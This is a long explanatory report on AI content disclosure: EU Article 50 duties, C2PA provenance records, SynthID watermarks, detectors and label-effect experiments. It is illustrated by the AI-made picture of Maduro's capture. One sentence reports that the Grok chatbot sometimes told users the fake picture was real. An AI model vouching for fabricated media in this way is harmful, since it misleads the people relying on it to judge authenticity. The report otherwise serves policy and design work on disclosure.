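# Designing AI disclosure signals for the people being deceived

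## AI labels, provenance records and watermarks: the basics

An AI disclosure signal is any mark or notice that indicates to a person or a machine that someone used artificial intelligence (AI) to make or alter a picture, video, recording or text. Examples include a small "AI" badge beside a post and a pattern in an image's pixels that only a detector can find. Such signals exist because people are poor at spotting synthetic media unaided, and because regulators have accepted them as a condition of allowing general-purpose AI. *The Indicator Guide to AI labels* (Mantzarlis, 2025) describes a "grand bargain" under which developers may build such tools but must invest in helping users recognise the output.

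Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, which began to apply on 2 August 2026, contains two duties that are easy to confuse. The provider, the company that supplies an AI system, must mark the output so that software can detect it. The deployer, anyone who uses the system professionally, must tell people when content is a deepfake, which is an AI-made or AI-altered picture, recording or video that resembles real people, places or events and that a viewer would mistake for authentic. A similar duty covers some published text. *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026), a voluntary guide to complying with Article 50, has one half on marking content for machines and another on labelling it for people.

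The law firm DLA Piper's *What the EU's new Code of Practice means for AI-generated content transparency* (2026) compares the EU's scheme to hallmarks on silver. An assay office stamps the silver with a tiny mark that any dealer can decode, and the shop tells the customer what the item is made of. Marking AI content for software and labelling it for people are likewise separate duties, and doing one does not fulfil the other. OpenAI warns customers in its help pages that its watermarks and metadata are meant for software to read and do not replace a visible notice. Platforms can still use marks to decide what to label. According to The Next Web's *YouTube will now automatically label AI-generated videos* (2026), YouTube's software checks for two kinds of mark when choosing which videos to label.

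### The main techniques

A visible label is a notice that people can perceive without special tools. It may be a line of text under a post, an icon in the corner of a video or a spoken disclaimer at the start of a recording. The EU offers a free icon built around the capital letters "AI". Most labels are part of the page or app that displays the content, not part of the file, so the label is usually lost when someone saves a labelled picture and posts it elsewhere.

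A visible watermark is a logo or piece of text inside the picture. Google's Gemini app has stamped its images with a small sparkle in the bottom-right corner, as tbreak describes. Unlike a platform's label, the sparkle stays with the picture wherever it is shared, unless someone crops it out. The word "watermark" causes confusion because Bontcheva and colleagues use it only for patterns that people cannot perceive, while in ordinary speech it means a visible logo.

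Signed metadata is a record attached to a file. Cameras have written dates and exposure settings into image files for decades, but anyone can rewrite those entries. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes an open standard for more secure metadata. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a report from Microsoft, which co-founded the coalition, describes how it works. The software that makes or edits a file records what it did and adds a cryptographic signature, which no longer checks out if anyone tampers with the record afterwards. These records are called Content Credentials. Camera makers and news organisations also use them to sign their work, so a file can have Content Credentials without AI being involved, and people have to open the record to find out whether it was.

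An invisible watermark is a change to the content too slight for people to notice. *SynthID-Image* (2025) describes how Google's watermark, SynthID, works for pictures: an encoder adds a pattern to the finished image, and a matching decoder looks for it later. The pattern holds far less information than a signed record, but it is in the pixels, so it may remain when the metadata is lost. OpenAI now puts both SynthID and Content Credentials into its images for this reason. For text, OpenAI's textGrain uses a secret key to nudge the model's random choices between words, and a detector with the same key checks whether the pattern appears more often than chance would allow. Short passages contain too few word choices for this check to work well, and the EU code exempts anything under 200 tokens, or about 150 English words.

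Fingerprinting identifies copies of a file without changing the file itself. A company computes a compact summary of the file, stores it in a database and later compares other files against it. The summary is loose enough that a resized or recompressed copy should still match, but the method can only find copies of files that were registered. Young and colleagues consider it too costly at scale and too uncertain for results shown to the public, though useful for manual forensic work. Bontcheva and colleagues allow providers to use it alongside marking but not instead of it.

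An AI detector needs no mark. It examines content for traces that generation tends to leave, such as odd textures or statistical regularities in the wording, and estimates whether the content is AI-generated. News reports unfortunately often use "detector" for the decoder that finds a watermark as well, though a decoder looks for a mark that an AI company deliberately added, while an AI detector makes an educated guess. Bontcheva and colleagues judged AI detectors not yet mature enough to meet the law's requirements.

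### One picture, from generator to viewer

On 3 January 2026, US forces seized the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro in Caracas. A picture of him flanked by American troops soon spread as the first photograph of him in custody. Its maker, who goes by Ian Weber, later spoke to the news agency AFP in an interview printed in The Star as *'Never expected this'* (2026). Weber had typed a one-line request in Spanish into Nano Banana Pro, the image generator in Gemini, and asked for a grainy photo. The table shows the likely state of each signal at each step as the picture spread. The forwarded message is hypothetical, but the other steps follow the recorded case.

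| Step | Visible watermark | Signed metadata | Invisible watermark | Who could tell that AI made it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the generator | Present | Present | Present | Anyone who knows the sparkle; C2PA software; Google's decoder |
| Posted on X | Cropped out | Probably stripped | Present | Google's decoder |
| Screenshot or photo of a screen | Gone | Gone | Weakened, sometimes unreadable | Google's decoder, on the better copies |
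| Forwarded in a private chat | Gone | Gone | No better than in the copy sent | A recipient who saves the picture and checks it |

The picture should originally have had three signals. Gemini added the sparkle and the SynthID pattern, and Google's *How we’re bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* had announced that Nano Banana Pro images made in the app would also include C2PA metadata. Weber cropped out the sparkle and posted the result on X within 20 minutes of President Trump announcing the raid.

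Uploading the picture probably removed its metadata. SoftwareSeni's *Durable Content Credentials* lists X, Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp among the services that routinely strip it. That is a software company's blog post and a weak source, but the claim fits Mantzarlis's tests, in which an AI video lost its metadata when he saved it to a laptop and uploaded it to another platform. The SynthID watermark remained, but nobody scrolling through X could see it. Some users asked Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, whether the picture was real, and it sometimes answered that it was.

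A screenshot is a new file that reproduces the pixels on the screen but none of the original's metadata. The European Broadcasting Union's *Photos of Nicolás Maduro's capture by U.S. forces are AI-generated* (2026) describes a version that looked like a photograph of a television screen with a news ticker, which made detection harder. In a cleaner copy, the union's fact-checkers found SynthID only in small areas, perhaps because someone had added grain and a date stamp. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, put several versions through Google's reverse image search, which labelled some "made with Google AI" but not others. Hany Farid, a digital forensics specialist at Berkeley, told the charity that heavy editing can damage or remove the watermark.

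Suppose someone sends one of these screenshots to a family WhatsApp group. The metadata is already gone, and any label the platform may have shown beside the post has stayed on the platform, so relatives who open the message have only the picture and what the sender says about it.

She could still check the picture by uploading it to Gemini, which looks for SynthID. A positive result is strong evidence that a Google tool made or altered the image. But she would first have to doubt the picture and then choose the right company's checker. OpenAI's public checker reports only on content from OpenAI's own tools, so it would have found nothing here. An empty result also doesn't rule out AI use. OpenAI explains in its help pages that the metadata may have been lost, the watermark may have degraded, or the file may come from a product that never included either.

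Two days after posting the picture, Weber wrote underneath that he had made it with AI, and almost nobody reacted. One repost of the picture on Facebook, by the conservative activist Benny Johnson, drew 14,000 shares, according to PolitiFact.

### Recipients, platforms and investigators

The three kinds of reader in that story need different things. The recipient is the ordinary person who comes across the content and may be deceived by it. Recipients have a few seconds, no tools to check the content and usually no suspicion, so labels and visible watermarks are normally the only signals that reach them.

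The platform is the service that carries the content. Its software can read marks on every upload and turn them into labels, but only if the company has set it up to. In early 2026, Indicator, a publication about digital deception, posted more than 200 AI-made images and videos to five platforms, which labelled them inconsistently.

Investigators are the fact-checkers, journalists, researchers, forensic analysts and police officers who examine content once someone doubts it. They have time to collect several copies and look for the least damaged one. PolitiFact did this with the Maduro picture and found uncropped versions in which Gemini confirmed the watermark. Investigators can also tolerate uncertainty. A faint or partial result that would only confuse the public may be a useful lead for someone who knows how often the tool errs.

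Signal designers already make some allowance for this. C2PA's guidance on displaying Content Credentials recommends four levels of detail: a small icon for everyone, a short summary, the full editing history, and a technical view for forensic work. Bontcheva and colleagues allow companies to restrict their text-watermark detectors to verified experts while the results remain unreliable. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) names journalists, platforms and ordinary people as users of its signals, but doesn't mention that what helps one group can hurt another. Weber told AFP that he left the original post up so that fact-checkers could still trace the picture, but this meant that recipients kept seeing an unlabelled fake.

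### "Made with AI" and "false"

None of these signals settles whether a claim is true. Weber's picture circulated with the true claim that US forces had captured Maduro, but it falsely suggested that a camera had recorded the scene. Full Fact pointed out that real footage shows him arriving in the US at night among people in black jackets rather than military fatigues.

In the same days, users shared a photograph of an American soldier beside a man with a bag over his head, claiming the man was Maduro. An AFP report published by eNCA, *AI, outdated visuals fuel misinformation after Maduro capture*, identifies it as a 2003 photograph of the captured Iraqi leader Saddam Hussein. CBS News was more cautious and attributed the identification to a 2023 Daily Mail article. The false claim was attached to a real photograph. A better documented example is a video of people tearing down a Maduro billboard,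 which spread as a reaction to the raid. Full Fact's *Viral video of protesters tearing down Maduro billboard is from 2024* (2026) traced it to protests eighteen months earlier.

An "AI-generated" label on Weber's picture would have been accurate, though a hasty reader might have concluded from it that Maduro was still free. The same label would have been wrong on the Saddam photograph, and its absence might have made the caption more believable. A signed, dated record could have exposed the caption if such records had existed in 2003. Full Fact distinguished the two problems, rating the AI picture "altered" and the billboard video "missing context". A process label, which describes how someone made the content, can express the verdict on the picture. The video needs a harm label, which warns that content may mislead however it was made.

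The people who write the standards acknowledge this limit. Bontcheva and colleagues state that disclosure informs people about artificial origin, not trustworthiness, and Young and colleagues say that signed records are only as good as the signer. Disclosure can also leave the origin itself unclear. A SynthID result does not show whether Google's tool generated the whole scene or changed part of a real photograph, and C2PA criticises the phrase "Made with AI" in its guidance for the same ambiguity.

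In practice, the two kinds of deception appear together. The monitoring company NewsGuard counted seven fabricated or misrepresented images and videos about the raid, which together drew more than 14 million views on X in under two days. Its analyst Chiara Vercellone told AFP that such material is harder to expose because it often comes close to what happened.

### The design problem

The signals that people can see are often easy to remove, and the more durable ones usually need a tool to read. Weber cropped out the sparkle. The SynthID pattern survived the crop, the upload and many of the copies, but people scrolling past would have needed a reason to doubt the picture and a Google product to check it with. Signed metadata holds the most information of the three but does worst here, because people need software to read it and a screenshot destroys it. Combining the signals helps, but it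 does not make the durable ones visible. Digital Pakistan reports that since August 2026 Google has let Gemini users switch off the visible watermark on images, videos and songs, while SynthID and the C2PA metadata stay in place. The change makes little difference to investigators, but it removes the only signal in the file that recipients could read for themselves.

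## Deciding who the signal is for: recipients, platforms or investigators

Recipients, platforms and investigators need different things from a signal, so a designer has to decide who will act on it before choosing its form. The table compares the three.

| | Recipient | Platform | Investigator |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they can do | Disbelieve the content, ignore it or decline to share it | Label, demote or remove it for everyone at once | Establish where it came from, then publish the finding or give evidence |
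| When they get the signal | While looking at the content, if someone has labelled it | At upload, before anyone has seen the content | Usually after the content has spread |
| Time to decide | Seconds | A moment for software, longer for staff | Hours to months |
| Tolerance for error | Low, because they cannot check | Low for labels and removals, higher for choosing what staff should review | Higher, if they have other evidence and know how the tool fails |
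| What they need to know | Whether the scene is real, in a few words | Which tool made or altered the file, in a form software can verify | The original file, its full history and the reasons behind each test result |

The more people will act on a detector's results without checking them, the more accurate it needs to be. Young and colleagues roughly estimate that Microsoft's in-house AI detectors could be right about 95% of the time on output from known generators when nobody is trying to fool them. Suppose a platform runs such a detector on a million uploads, 100,000 of them AI-made, and it errs equally often on both kinds. It would miss 5,000 AI files and flag 45,000 human-made ones, so almost a third of its AI labels would be wrong. An analyst with one disputed photograph could still use the same detector, because she can weigh its result against the shadows, the weather records and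 the history of the account that posted it.

Young and colleagues recommend showing the public only high-confidence results and giving weaker ones to forensic investigators. They examined 60 combinations of results from signed metadata, watermarks and fingerprints, and found that only 20 justified high confidence. In each of those, the file exactly matched a valid signed record, which was either attached to it or recovered through a watermark. Cropping a picture breaks the match, so the rule, applied strictly, would have kept a warning from people who saw the cropped picture of Maduro, even though Google's decoder could find the watermark in it. Young and colleagues do allow weaker results to be shown publicly if the display clearly distinguishes them from high-confidence ones, and a designer who cares about recipients will need that exception.

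Some investigators are also less comfortable with uncertainty than the table suggests. *Holding the Line* (Schellmann, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), a Princeton report on a workshop with journalists and technologists, describes reporters who had no use for a 70% rating that an image was not AI-generated. They have to tell readers yes or no, and they often cannot explain how the tool produced the number. A good tool for newsrooms would therefore show its reasons. But detailed output also helps forgers learn to evade a detector, so Young and colleagues advise giving trusted partners only a "fake" or "real" verdict. That would give newsrooms a clear answer, but not the reasons they need to defend it.

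### The best case for each reader

The case for putting recipients first is mainly about timing, because deception happens when someone sees or hears the content. Tech Policy Press' *A Policy Playbook to Inoculate the Public Against AI Text Falsehoods* reports on a review by the International Panel on the Information Environment, which found one remedy that held up consistently across studies: giving people accurate context before they encounter misleading content. The review concerned AI-written text, and a label beside a video comes slightly later than that remedy would. But the finding counts against relying on a correction the next day. Recipients also have little else to go on. Schellmann and colleagues note that people judge online information by quick cues such as search ranking, engagement counts and professional-looking design, which AI tools and bots can now fake easily.

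The case for designing the signal for platforms is that they can act early and on every copy. In *AI Content Must Now Carry a Label*, Katz (2026), who works for Encypher, a company with a commercial interest in the matter, calls signed records the best chance of telling what is real. Katz cites a fabricated recording, spread two days before Slovakia's 2023 election, in which a leading candidate and a journalist appeared to discuss rigging the vote. If the file had carried a mark and the platforms had read it, they could have labelled the recording at upload, while voters still had time to hear that it was fake.

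That condition may well not hold, because the forger chooses the tool. The blog Low Entropy argues that marking fakes works against a determined adversary only when virtually all fakes have marks that are very hard to remove. Otherwise, deceivers will use a generator that adds none. Young and colleagues also expect malicious content from open-source models to arrive unmarked. Platform marks will mostly catch people like Ian Weber, who made the Maduro picture in an ordinary consumer app. There are many such people, so the marks are still worth adding. Low Entropy argues for marking genuine content instead, which may help even if only some outlets do it.

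The case for designing signals for investigators is strongest where a decision depends on a picture being genuine. Ibrahim (2026), in *Image Authentication Should be a Condition of AI Decisions*, gives insurance claims and drone strikes as examples, and wants cameras to sign images as they capture them. Ibrahim works for Truepic, which sells that technology. A more critical blog post, flyingpenguin's *Cryptographic Provenance of C2PA Ain’t Gonna Stop Deepfakes*, similarly argues that signed records help courts, newsrooms and banks but don't solve the ordinary viewer's problem.

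Investigators also need full editing histories because a short label can mislead even when it is accurate. In one attack that Young and colleagues describe, someone makes a trivial change to a genuine photograph with an AI tool and lets the tool sign the result. The record correctly shows that AI modified the picture, but a crude "AI" label based on it would discredit the whole photograph. An investigator who can see a thumbnail of the original and the region that changed is much harder to fool.

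### Has provenance been oversold?

Investigators have the most to lose if signed records are weaker than advertised, because they may present one in court or publish it in a news story. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) formally analyse the C2PA specifications in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*. The consultancy Rubinlake, in its assessment *Digital Provenance*, summarises their conclusion that the current specifications fail to achieve their claimed security goals and that relying on them too early may mislead users, platforms and policymakers.

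One weakness is that the signer may have put a false statement in the record. Young and colleagues explain that the owner of an ordinary PC has administrator rights and can alter the program that writes the record. The owner could make it sign an AI image as a camera photograph. Signing on a well-run company's servers is much harder to subvert. C2PA has begun to grade signing certificates by the security of the device or software, but in January 2026 it had no guidance on how to show those grades to the public.

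Other critics object to the promises made about provenance systems. Rubinlake cites a commentary from the research organisation RAND, *Overpromising on Digital Provenance and Security*, as a warning about what these systems can deliver, and repeats the caution that a record of origin does not make content accurate. Gillmor and Stanley (2024) of the American Civil Liberties Union make the broadest criticism, calling content authentication futile in *Attempts at a Technological Solution to Disinformation Will Do More Harm*.

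Clearer wording can fix an exaggerated promise. The security flaws are more serious, but how much they matter depends on the reader. They give an investigator a strong reason to treat a signed record as one piece of evidence among several. For a recipient deciding whether to share a video, the more common problem is that the video has no signed record.

Detailed histories can also endanger people who never used AI. Mike Masnick retells a scenario from the human rights group WITNESS in *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (2026). A documentary filmmaker wants to pass footage of corporate wrongdoing to reporters anonymously, but her production software supports C2PA and asked for her name, email address and country when she installed it. C2PA requires companies to let users opt in before recording personal information, but the filmmaker had filled in what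 looked like a standard form. Designers should therefore ask for that consent separately and keep identity out of the record by default.

### C2PA's four levels

C2PA's guidance names four groups of users: consumers, creators, publishers and verifiers. C2PA tries to serve them all from one signed record by dividing its display into four levels, L1 to L4, so that each group can open as much detail as it needs.

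L1 is a small indicator beside the content, by default the Content Credentials pin. The pin shows that a signed record exists, and a warning badge can show that something is wrong with the record. Recipients see the indicator if the platform displays it, but the pin alone does not show whether AI was involved. Recipients at risk of deception most need a statement about AI, which C2PA makes optional at L1, though it notes that the law may require one.

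L2 is a short summary that includes the signer, the time of signing and how the file was created. C2PA describes it as useful for typical consumers. They usually have to tap, click or hover to open it, so it will mostly reach people who already have a question about the file. L3 adds the editing history and the source files, which suits creators checking their own records and amateurs willing to spend a few minutes on a suspicious picture. L4 shows all the technical data, generally in separate tools for journalists, forensic experts and legal teams.

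Even L4 can display only what the record contains. C2PA lets creators withhold their editing history, except for the use of generative AI, and permits later redactions, for example to protect a photographer's privacy. It also recommends that companies hide malformed records from viewers or replace them with an error message. This avoids confusing recipients, but a tampered record may be an investigator's best clue, so forensic tools should still show it.

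The platform's software reads the record directly, so none of the levels is meant for the platform. But the company that displays the content decides whether anyone else sees L1, L2 or L3. Schellmann and colleagues describe a news organisation that keeps signed records intact in its own systems but loses them on publication because its publishing software does not support them. Readers therefore do not even get the pin, though staff can examine the full record. C2PA lists user research as unfinished and has yet to recommend versions of L2 for different audiences, so it is still largely assuming which level suits which readers.

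### Label fatigue and the burden on users

If labels appear everywhere, people may stop noticing them. CCIA Europe's *AI Act’s Transparency Code Risks User Fatigue and Technical Deadlock, Roundtable Concludes* (2025) warns of "banner blindness" if spell-checked emails and filtered photos all need notices. A study by Joan Barata, launched at the same event, argues that the EU code should focus on systems with a real risk of impersonation or deception and exempt tools for tasks such as spell-checking and cropping. CCIA is a technology industry association with an interest in lighter duties, and its press release gives no data on fatigue.

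The concern is still plausible, but it is fairly easy to address. Companies can put invisible marks on all AI output without tiring anyone, and platforms can reserve visible labels for content that is likely to deceive. However, C2PA warns of the implied truth effect, in which people who see labels on some AI content become more inclined to believe anything unlabelled. A platform that labels selectively should say so, and should cover the risky categories as completely as it can.

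The burden-shifting objection is harder to answer with better design. *Understanding AI transparency* (Helberger, Miotto and Cools, 2026) argues that labels "place the full burden of interpretation on users" if people cannot also filter, prioritise or opt out of AI content. WITNESS's *Synthetic Media, Generative AI and Deepfakes* (2023) criticises "spot with your eyes" advice for leaving all the responsibility with consumers, and asks for firm responsibility across the AI, technology and information industries. The flyingpenguin post's proposal to train people's perception with large numbers of examples is open to the same criticism.

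In a March 2026 submission, summarised in its *Our Work on AI*, WITNESS still asks for clear deepfake labels, along with machine-readable marks, privacy protections and access to detection tools. A label shifts the burden to recipients when a company uses it as a substitute for acting. A designer can test for this by assuming that every recipient ignores the label. If serious harm would follow, the platform or the AI company has to do more than inform people.

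### Platform power and late proof

Giving platforms the leading role lets a few companies decide what everyone else learns. Schellmann and colleagues argue that platforms earn money from attention whether or not the content is true, and that they usually add labels under pressure from advertisers or regulators. Social media companies sit on C2PA's steering committee, but their services still strip metadata. Microsoft may not be an exception. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft's research argues AI media authentication doesn't work reliably*, it is unclear whether the company will carry out its own researchers' recommendations.

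Young and colleagues recommend that platforms preserve signed records and let users download them. This would at least make platforms easier to check, because someone who disputes a label, or the lack of one, could examine the evidence without relying on the platform's interpretation. It would not help with files that never had a record, so outside audits and legal duties would still be needed.

Investigators are independent of the platforms but tend to be late. Misleading images of the Maduro raid, for example, had millions of views within two days. Wojciak and anlen (2025), in *Five Things 2025 Taught Us About AI Deception and Detection*, find that the capacity to detect and respond to such fakes still lags behind the technology that makes them.

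WITNESS organises experts in advance through its Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, which has connected journalists, human rights defenders and fact-checkers with forensic specialists in real time since 2023. Its *Reality Check* describes a regional version set up for Brazil's 2026 election. This speeds up forensic work, but specialists can examine only a small share of what circulates. WITNESS (2025) also reports that detectors are highly accurate when one person speaks to the camera with clear sound, but less effective with poor recordings, layered manipulation and a wider range of languages. Rapid forensic help is best kept for disputes where a wrong answer would do great damage.

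### Three cases

The right order of priority depends on when the harm happens and whether it depends on anyone believing the content.

Wojciak and anlen mention a wave of deceptive media during the 2025 war between Iran and Israel. If a realistic clip of a missile hitting an apartment block appears in people's feeds on the first night of such a war, the signal should serve recipients first, because they may panic or share the clip before any investigator has finished examining it. The platform should check for marks at upload and, if it finds a reliable one, attach a plain notice that people can see from the first view onwards without tapping anything.

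If the platform finds no mark but its detector flags the clip as likely AI-generated, the error rates above are too high to justify a public "AI-generated" label. It would be better to slow the clip's spread while a person reviews it. A genuine uploader loses some reach, but the platform can lift the restriction. If fact-checkers then establish that the strike never happened, the platform can add a harm label that says so. It should not treat a missing signature as suspicious in itself. Young and colleagues point out that people who film atrocities may have no access to provenance tools, and a bystander's real footage of a strike could be what a government wants the public to doubt.

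In the second case, a reporter receives a noisy phone recording in which a minister seems to discuss a bribe. The minister says the recording is AI-generated. Digital Watch's *Deepfakes for good or bad?* reports on a session where Sam Gregory of WITNESS described politicians dismissing real recordings as AI-generated, and other recordings that nobody could prove real or fake. The reporter is the investigator, and her needs come first. She should ask for the file as the phone saved it and check it for a signed record or a watermark, though the absence of both proves nothing.

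An AI detector is unlikely to settle whether the recording is real. Young and colleagues describe fake audio as hard to detect because languages, accents, recording quality and compression vary so much. The reporter can send the file to specialists, but she should also look for other evidence, such as people who were in the room or records of where the minister was that day. Until she has a finding, a platform that carries the recording should not label it as AI just because the minister denies it, since any politician could then easily discredit a real recording. If the evidence supports the recording, her newsroom should explain publicly how it checked but keep the full technical record private to protect the source. If the specialists cannot decide, she should not present the recording as genuine.

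The third case is a non-consensual sexual image. Katz describes pornographic deepfakes of Taylor Swift that drew more than 45 million views on X in less than 24 hours in 2024, and lists them among the harms that provenance metadata might have reduced. A visible label would have helped very little, because many viewers probably knew the pictures were fake, and the violation does not depend on viewers believing they are real. Young and colleagues considered 14 areas of risk, including non-consensual intimate imagery. They expected every marking method to have low benefits in some of these areas, but do not say which areas.

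The platform should therefore come first, and its job is to remove the image. Fingerprints are more useful here than labels, because after one confirmed report the platform can use them to find copies and block new uploads. Staff should review uncertain matches, since fingerprints loose enough to catch altered copies can also match innocent pictures. The same rule should apply whether the image is real or synthetic. If removal depended on proof of AI use, the woman in the picture would have to prove that the image was synthetic while strangers kept sharing it.

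A watermark or signed record can still help afterwards, because it may show which company's tool made the image, and the company may be able to trace the account. Where the law allows, the platform should keep a restricted copy of the file and its upload records for the police before removing the image from public view.

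## Deciding what the label should say about the content

A label can describe how the content was made (a process label), warn that it may mislead (a harm label) or show where the file came from (a provenance label). Publishers can put a provenance label on a real photograph as well as a synthetic picture.

Ian Weber's picture of Maduro could have had any of these labels: "Made with Google AI", "This is not a photograph of Maduro's capture", or "Created in Gemini on 3 January 2026". All three would have been accurate, but each depends on knowing something different.

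| Message | What the labeller must know | What the labeller can leave open | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process: "AI made this" | That someone used AI, and for how much of the content | Whether the post is true | Calling a retouched photograph AI-made |
| Harm: "This may mislead" | What the post leads people to believe, and why they would be wrong | How someone made the content | Accusing an honest poster of deception |
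| Provenance: "This is where the file came from" | Who signed the record, and that the record belongs to this file | Whether the caption is true or the scene staged | Trusting a dishonest signer, or treating a gap in the record as a sign of forgery |

The company that runs the generator can say with near certainty how content was made when it is created. Anyone who labels the content later depends on a mark, the uploader's word or an AI detector, and a mark often does not show how much the tool changed.

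A label's claim about harm applies to the post more than to the file. The 2003 photograph of Saddam Hussein is harmless in a history article but misleading under a caption that names Maduro, so someone, usually a fact-checker, has to judge each new use of it.

### How process and harm labels affect belief

*Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of label in two survey experiments with Americans. Each participant saw one social media post containing an image that journalists or fact-checkers had identified as AI-made and misleading. Participants first rated how likely they were to share, like or comment on the post, or to look for more information. After an unrelated task, they rated how much they believed the post's main claims.

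The first experiment, in October 2023, had 3,223 participants and 14 posts. Participants saw their post either without a label or with one of four: "AI-Generated", "Artificial", "Manipulated" or "False". Compared with no label, "AI-Generated" lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations, "False" by 0.23 and "Manipulated" by 0.27. These shifts are small. If beliefs followed a bell curve, a drop of 0.14 would move someone from the middle of the unlabelled group to about its 44th percentile, and a drop of 0.27 to about its 39th. The difference from "AI-Generated" was statistically significant for "Manipulated" but not for "False".

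In December 2023 the researchers ran a second experiment with 4,356 new participants and 29 posts, this time assembling the labels from parts. A label could describe the image as AI-generated, describe it more loosely as edited or digitally altered, or omit how it was made. It could also include a warning that the image "could mislead people". The label that combined the AI wording with the warning lowered belief by 0.34, the largest drop in either experiment.

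The 0.34 and 0.14 figures come from different experiments, so comparing them doesn't show that the warning more than doubles the effect of an AI label. The averages that Wittenberg and colleagues report for the second experiment imply that the AI wording alone lowered belief by about 0.23, and the warning alone by about 0.21. Adding the warning to an AI label therefore lowered belief by only about 0.11 more. The researchers found no sign that either message strengthened the other.

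Plain AI labels had little effect on what people said they would do. They lowered the stated likelihood of sharing by 0.04 in the first experiment and 0.07 in the second, and neither figure is distinguishable from zero. In the first experiment, the other three labels all reduced sharing, liking and looking for more information. In the second, the effects were smaller, and many were no longer significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The evidence that harm wording reduces belief is better than the evidence that it reduces sharing.

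Participants rated "AI-Generated" as much more useful than the bare warning for understanding how the image was made. In the second experiment, they also found it more useful for judging whether the content was true, perhaps because only the AI label gave them a reason to doubt the image. A harm label should therefore give its reason, for example "AI-generated image. Police say no such arrest took place."

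The main limit of both experiments is that every image was AI-made and misleading, so believing the post less was always the right response. They cannot show whether the same label would make people doubt a true report with an AI illustration. The setting was also artificial, because participants saw a single post and only said what they intended to do. Some admitted missing the small banner at first glance. They also took part in late 2023, when many people knew little about generative AI. Finally, fact-checkers had examined every image beforehand, so participants saw the warning together with the picture, whereas the first viewers on a real platform would rarely see both at once.

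### Provenance labels on real photographs

A provenance label on a genuine picture serves a different purpose, because the publisher wants people to believe the picture. *C2PA Provenance Labels Increase Trust in Digital News Platforms Across Western Countries* (Trattner, Forstner and colleagues, 2026) tested such labels on 6,114 people in the US, the UK and Norway. Each participant saw six previews of news articles, three from a widely trusted outlet and three from a less trusted one (in the UK, BBC News and The Sun).

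The picture in each preview had one of four levels of provenance information: none, a Content Credentials logo, a summary with the source, date and location, or a full panel that also described the edits and how someone had verified the image. On a seven-point scale, trust in the outlet was 0.13 points higher with the logo than with no label, 0.29 higher with the summary and 0.50 higher with the full panel. The perceived credibility of the outlet's images was 0.09, 0.54 and 0.77 points higher, respectively. In the US, the logo alone did not raise trust.

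C2PA's four-level display shows a small pin and usually hides the summary until the reader taps, so most readers would see something close to the logo-only version, which helped least. A news site that wants the larger benefit should print the main facts, such as the photographer, place and date, under the picture.

It is less clear that the extra trust was deserved. Trattner and colleagues used only stock and editorial photographs, mostly with stories about finance and economics, and left out generated images. The researchers supplied details of a picture's origin when these were not public, and used standard placeholder text for the edits. Participants could not check any of this and still trusted the outlets more. The less trusted outlets gained slightly more than the trusted ones. This helps an honest publisher with a poor reputation, but a dishonest publisher that signs its own fakes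 might gain in the same way. The experiment cannot rule this out because it contained no fakes.

According to Trattner and colleagues, an earlier experiment by Feng and colleagues (2023) found that provenance labels on social media helped people detect manipulative content but also reduced trust in credible sources. When honest content had an incomplete provenance record, people took the gap as a reason to doubt it.

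The two findings are compatible because Trattner and colleagues filled in every detail their labels called for, whereas real records often have gaps. Some cameras and editing programs do not support the standard. A designer should therefore describe a gap neutrally, for example "Signed by the newspaper; earlier history not recorded", and use a warning symbol only when something contradicts the record, such as a signature that no longer matches the file.

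Miotto and Helberger, commenting on the first draft of the EU's code of practice, propose a more ambitious "quality" label that would explain how a publisher used AI and what it did to keep the content trustworthy. This might give honest publishers a reason to disclose, since a plain AI label mostly works as a warning against them. But the publisher would be vouching for itself, so recipients would need some outside check on the safeguards.

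More detail about AI use can also lower trust. *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) describes research in which detailed disclosures on news articles led readers to check sources more often but trust the articles less, even though they preferred having the detail. If the label is meant to reduce deception, more checking is at least partly a success, though a publisher might call the result a failure.

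### Where editing ends and AI content begins

A process label can work badly on edited photographs. In 2024 Meta began labelling images "Made with AI" when its software found industry-standard AI signals in them, and photographers complained that the label appeared on real photographs after minor retouching. Meta changed the wording to "AI info" in July. In September it moved the label into the post's menu for images that people had edited, but not generated, with AI.

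Meta made the mistake of labeling a picture as made by AI when its software could establish only that someone had used an AI tool on the file. The label "AI info" is hard to call false, but it is so vague that a recipient cannot tell whether AI was used to remove a dust spot or to invent a riot.

The photographers' worry is common among people who make content. LeeYouk interviewed a producer of finance posts who used generative fill, an AI tool that adds new material to part of a picture, to make images fit a magazine layout. The producer considered this a minor adjustment and had not disclosed it, fearing that viewers would assume the whole post was AI-generated and scroll past. This was one of only six interviews, but Miotto and Helberger also warn that a label that says only "AI-generated" may lead people to think AI produced everything. They cite research in which a significant share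 of participants wanted to know whether an image was fully or partly AI-generated.

Separate labels for generated and edited content would answer much of this complaint, but someone still has to decide which edits are too small to mention. The European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), published on 20 July, are the most detailed guide to that decision. They set one threshold for the machine-readable mark and another for the visible deepfake label.

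Whether output needs a mark depends on what the AI did to the original. A provider does not have to mark output when its system only assists with standard editing or does not substantially alter the user's material. The European Commission defines standard editing as preparing existing content for publication without generating new content. Its examples include minor cropping and colour correction, noise reduction, removing red-eye and blurring faces. An edit requires a mark when it materially affects the meaning, style or intent of the original. Examples include replacing a face, changing someone's skin colour, and adding or removing objects in a way that changes the meaning.

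Some of these choices are debatable. According to the law firm Covington, the earlier draft treated colourising a black-and-white image as a substantive change that needed a mark. The final text exempts it. But colourising software has to guess the colours, and a viewer may think the camera recorded the colour of a flag or uniform. A museum or newspaper should mention colourisation even though the provider does not have to mark it.

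The visible label is for deepfakes, and content counts as one only if it meets all four of these criteria:

1. **Resemblance.** The content is highly similar to its subject, though it does not have to be identical.
2. **An existing subject.** The subject exists, could plausibly exist or could have existed. An invented but believable politician counts, and a dragon does not.
3. **A person, object, place, entity or event.** "Entity" here means an animal or another living thing.
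4. **False appearance.** The content would wrongly appear authentic or truthful to a person who sees or hears it.

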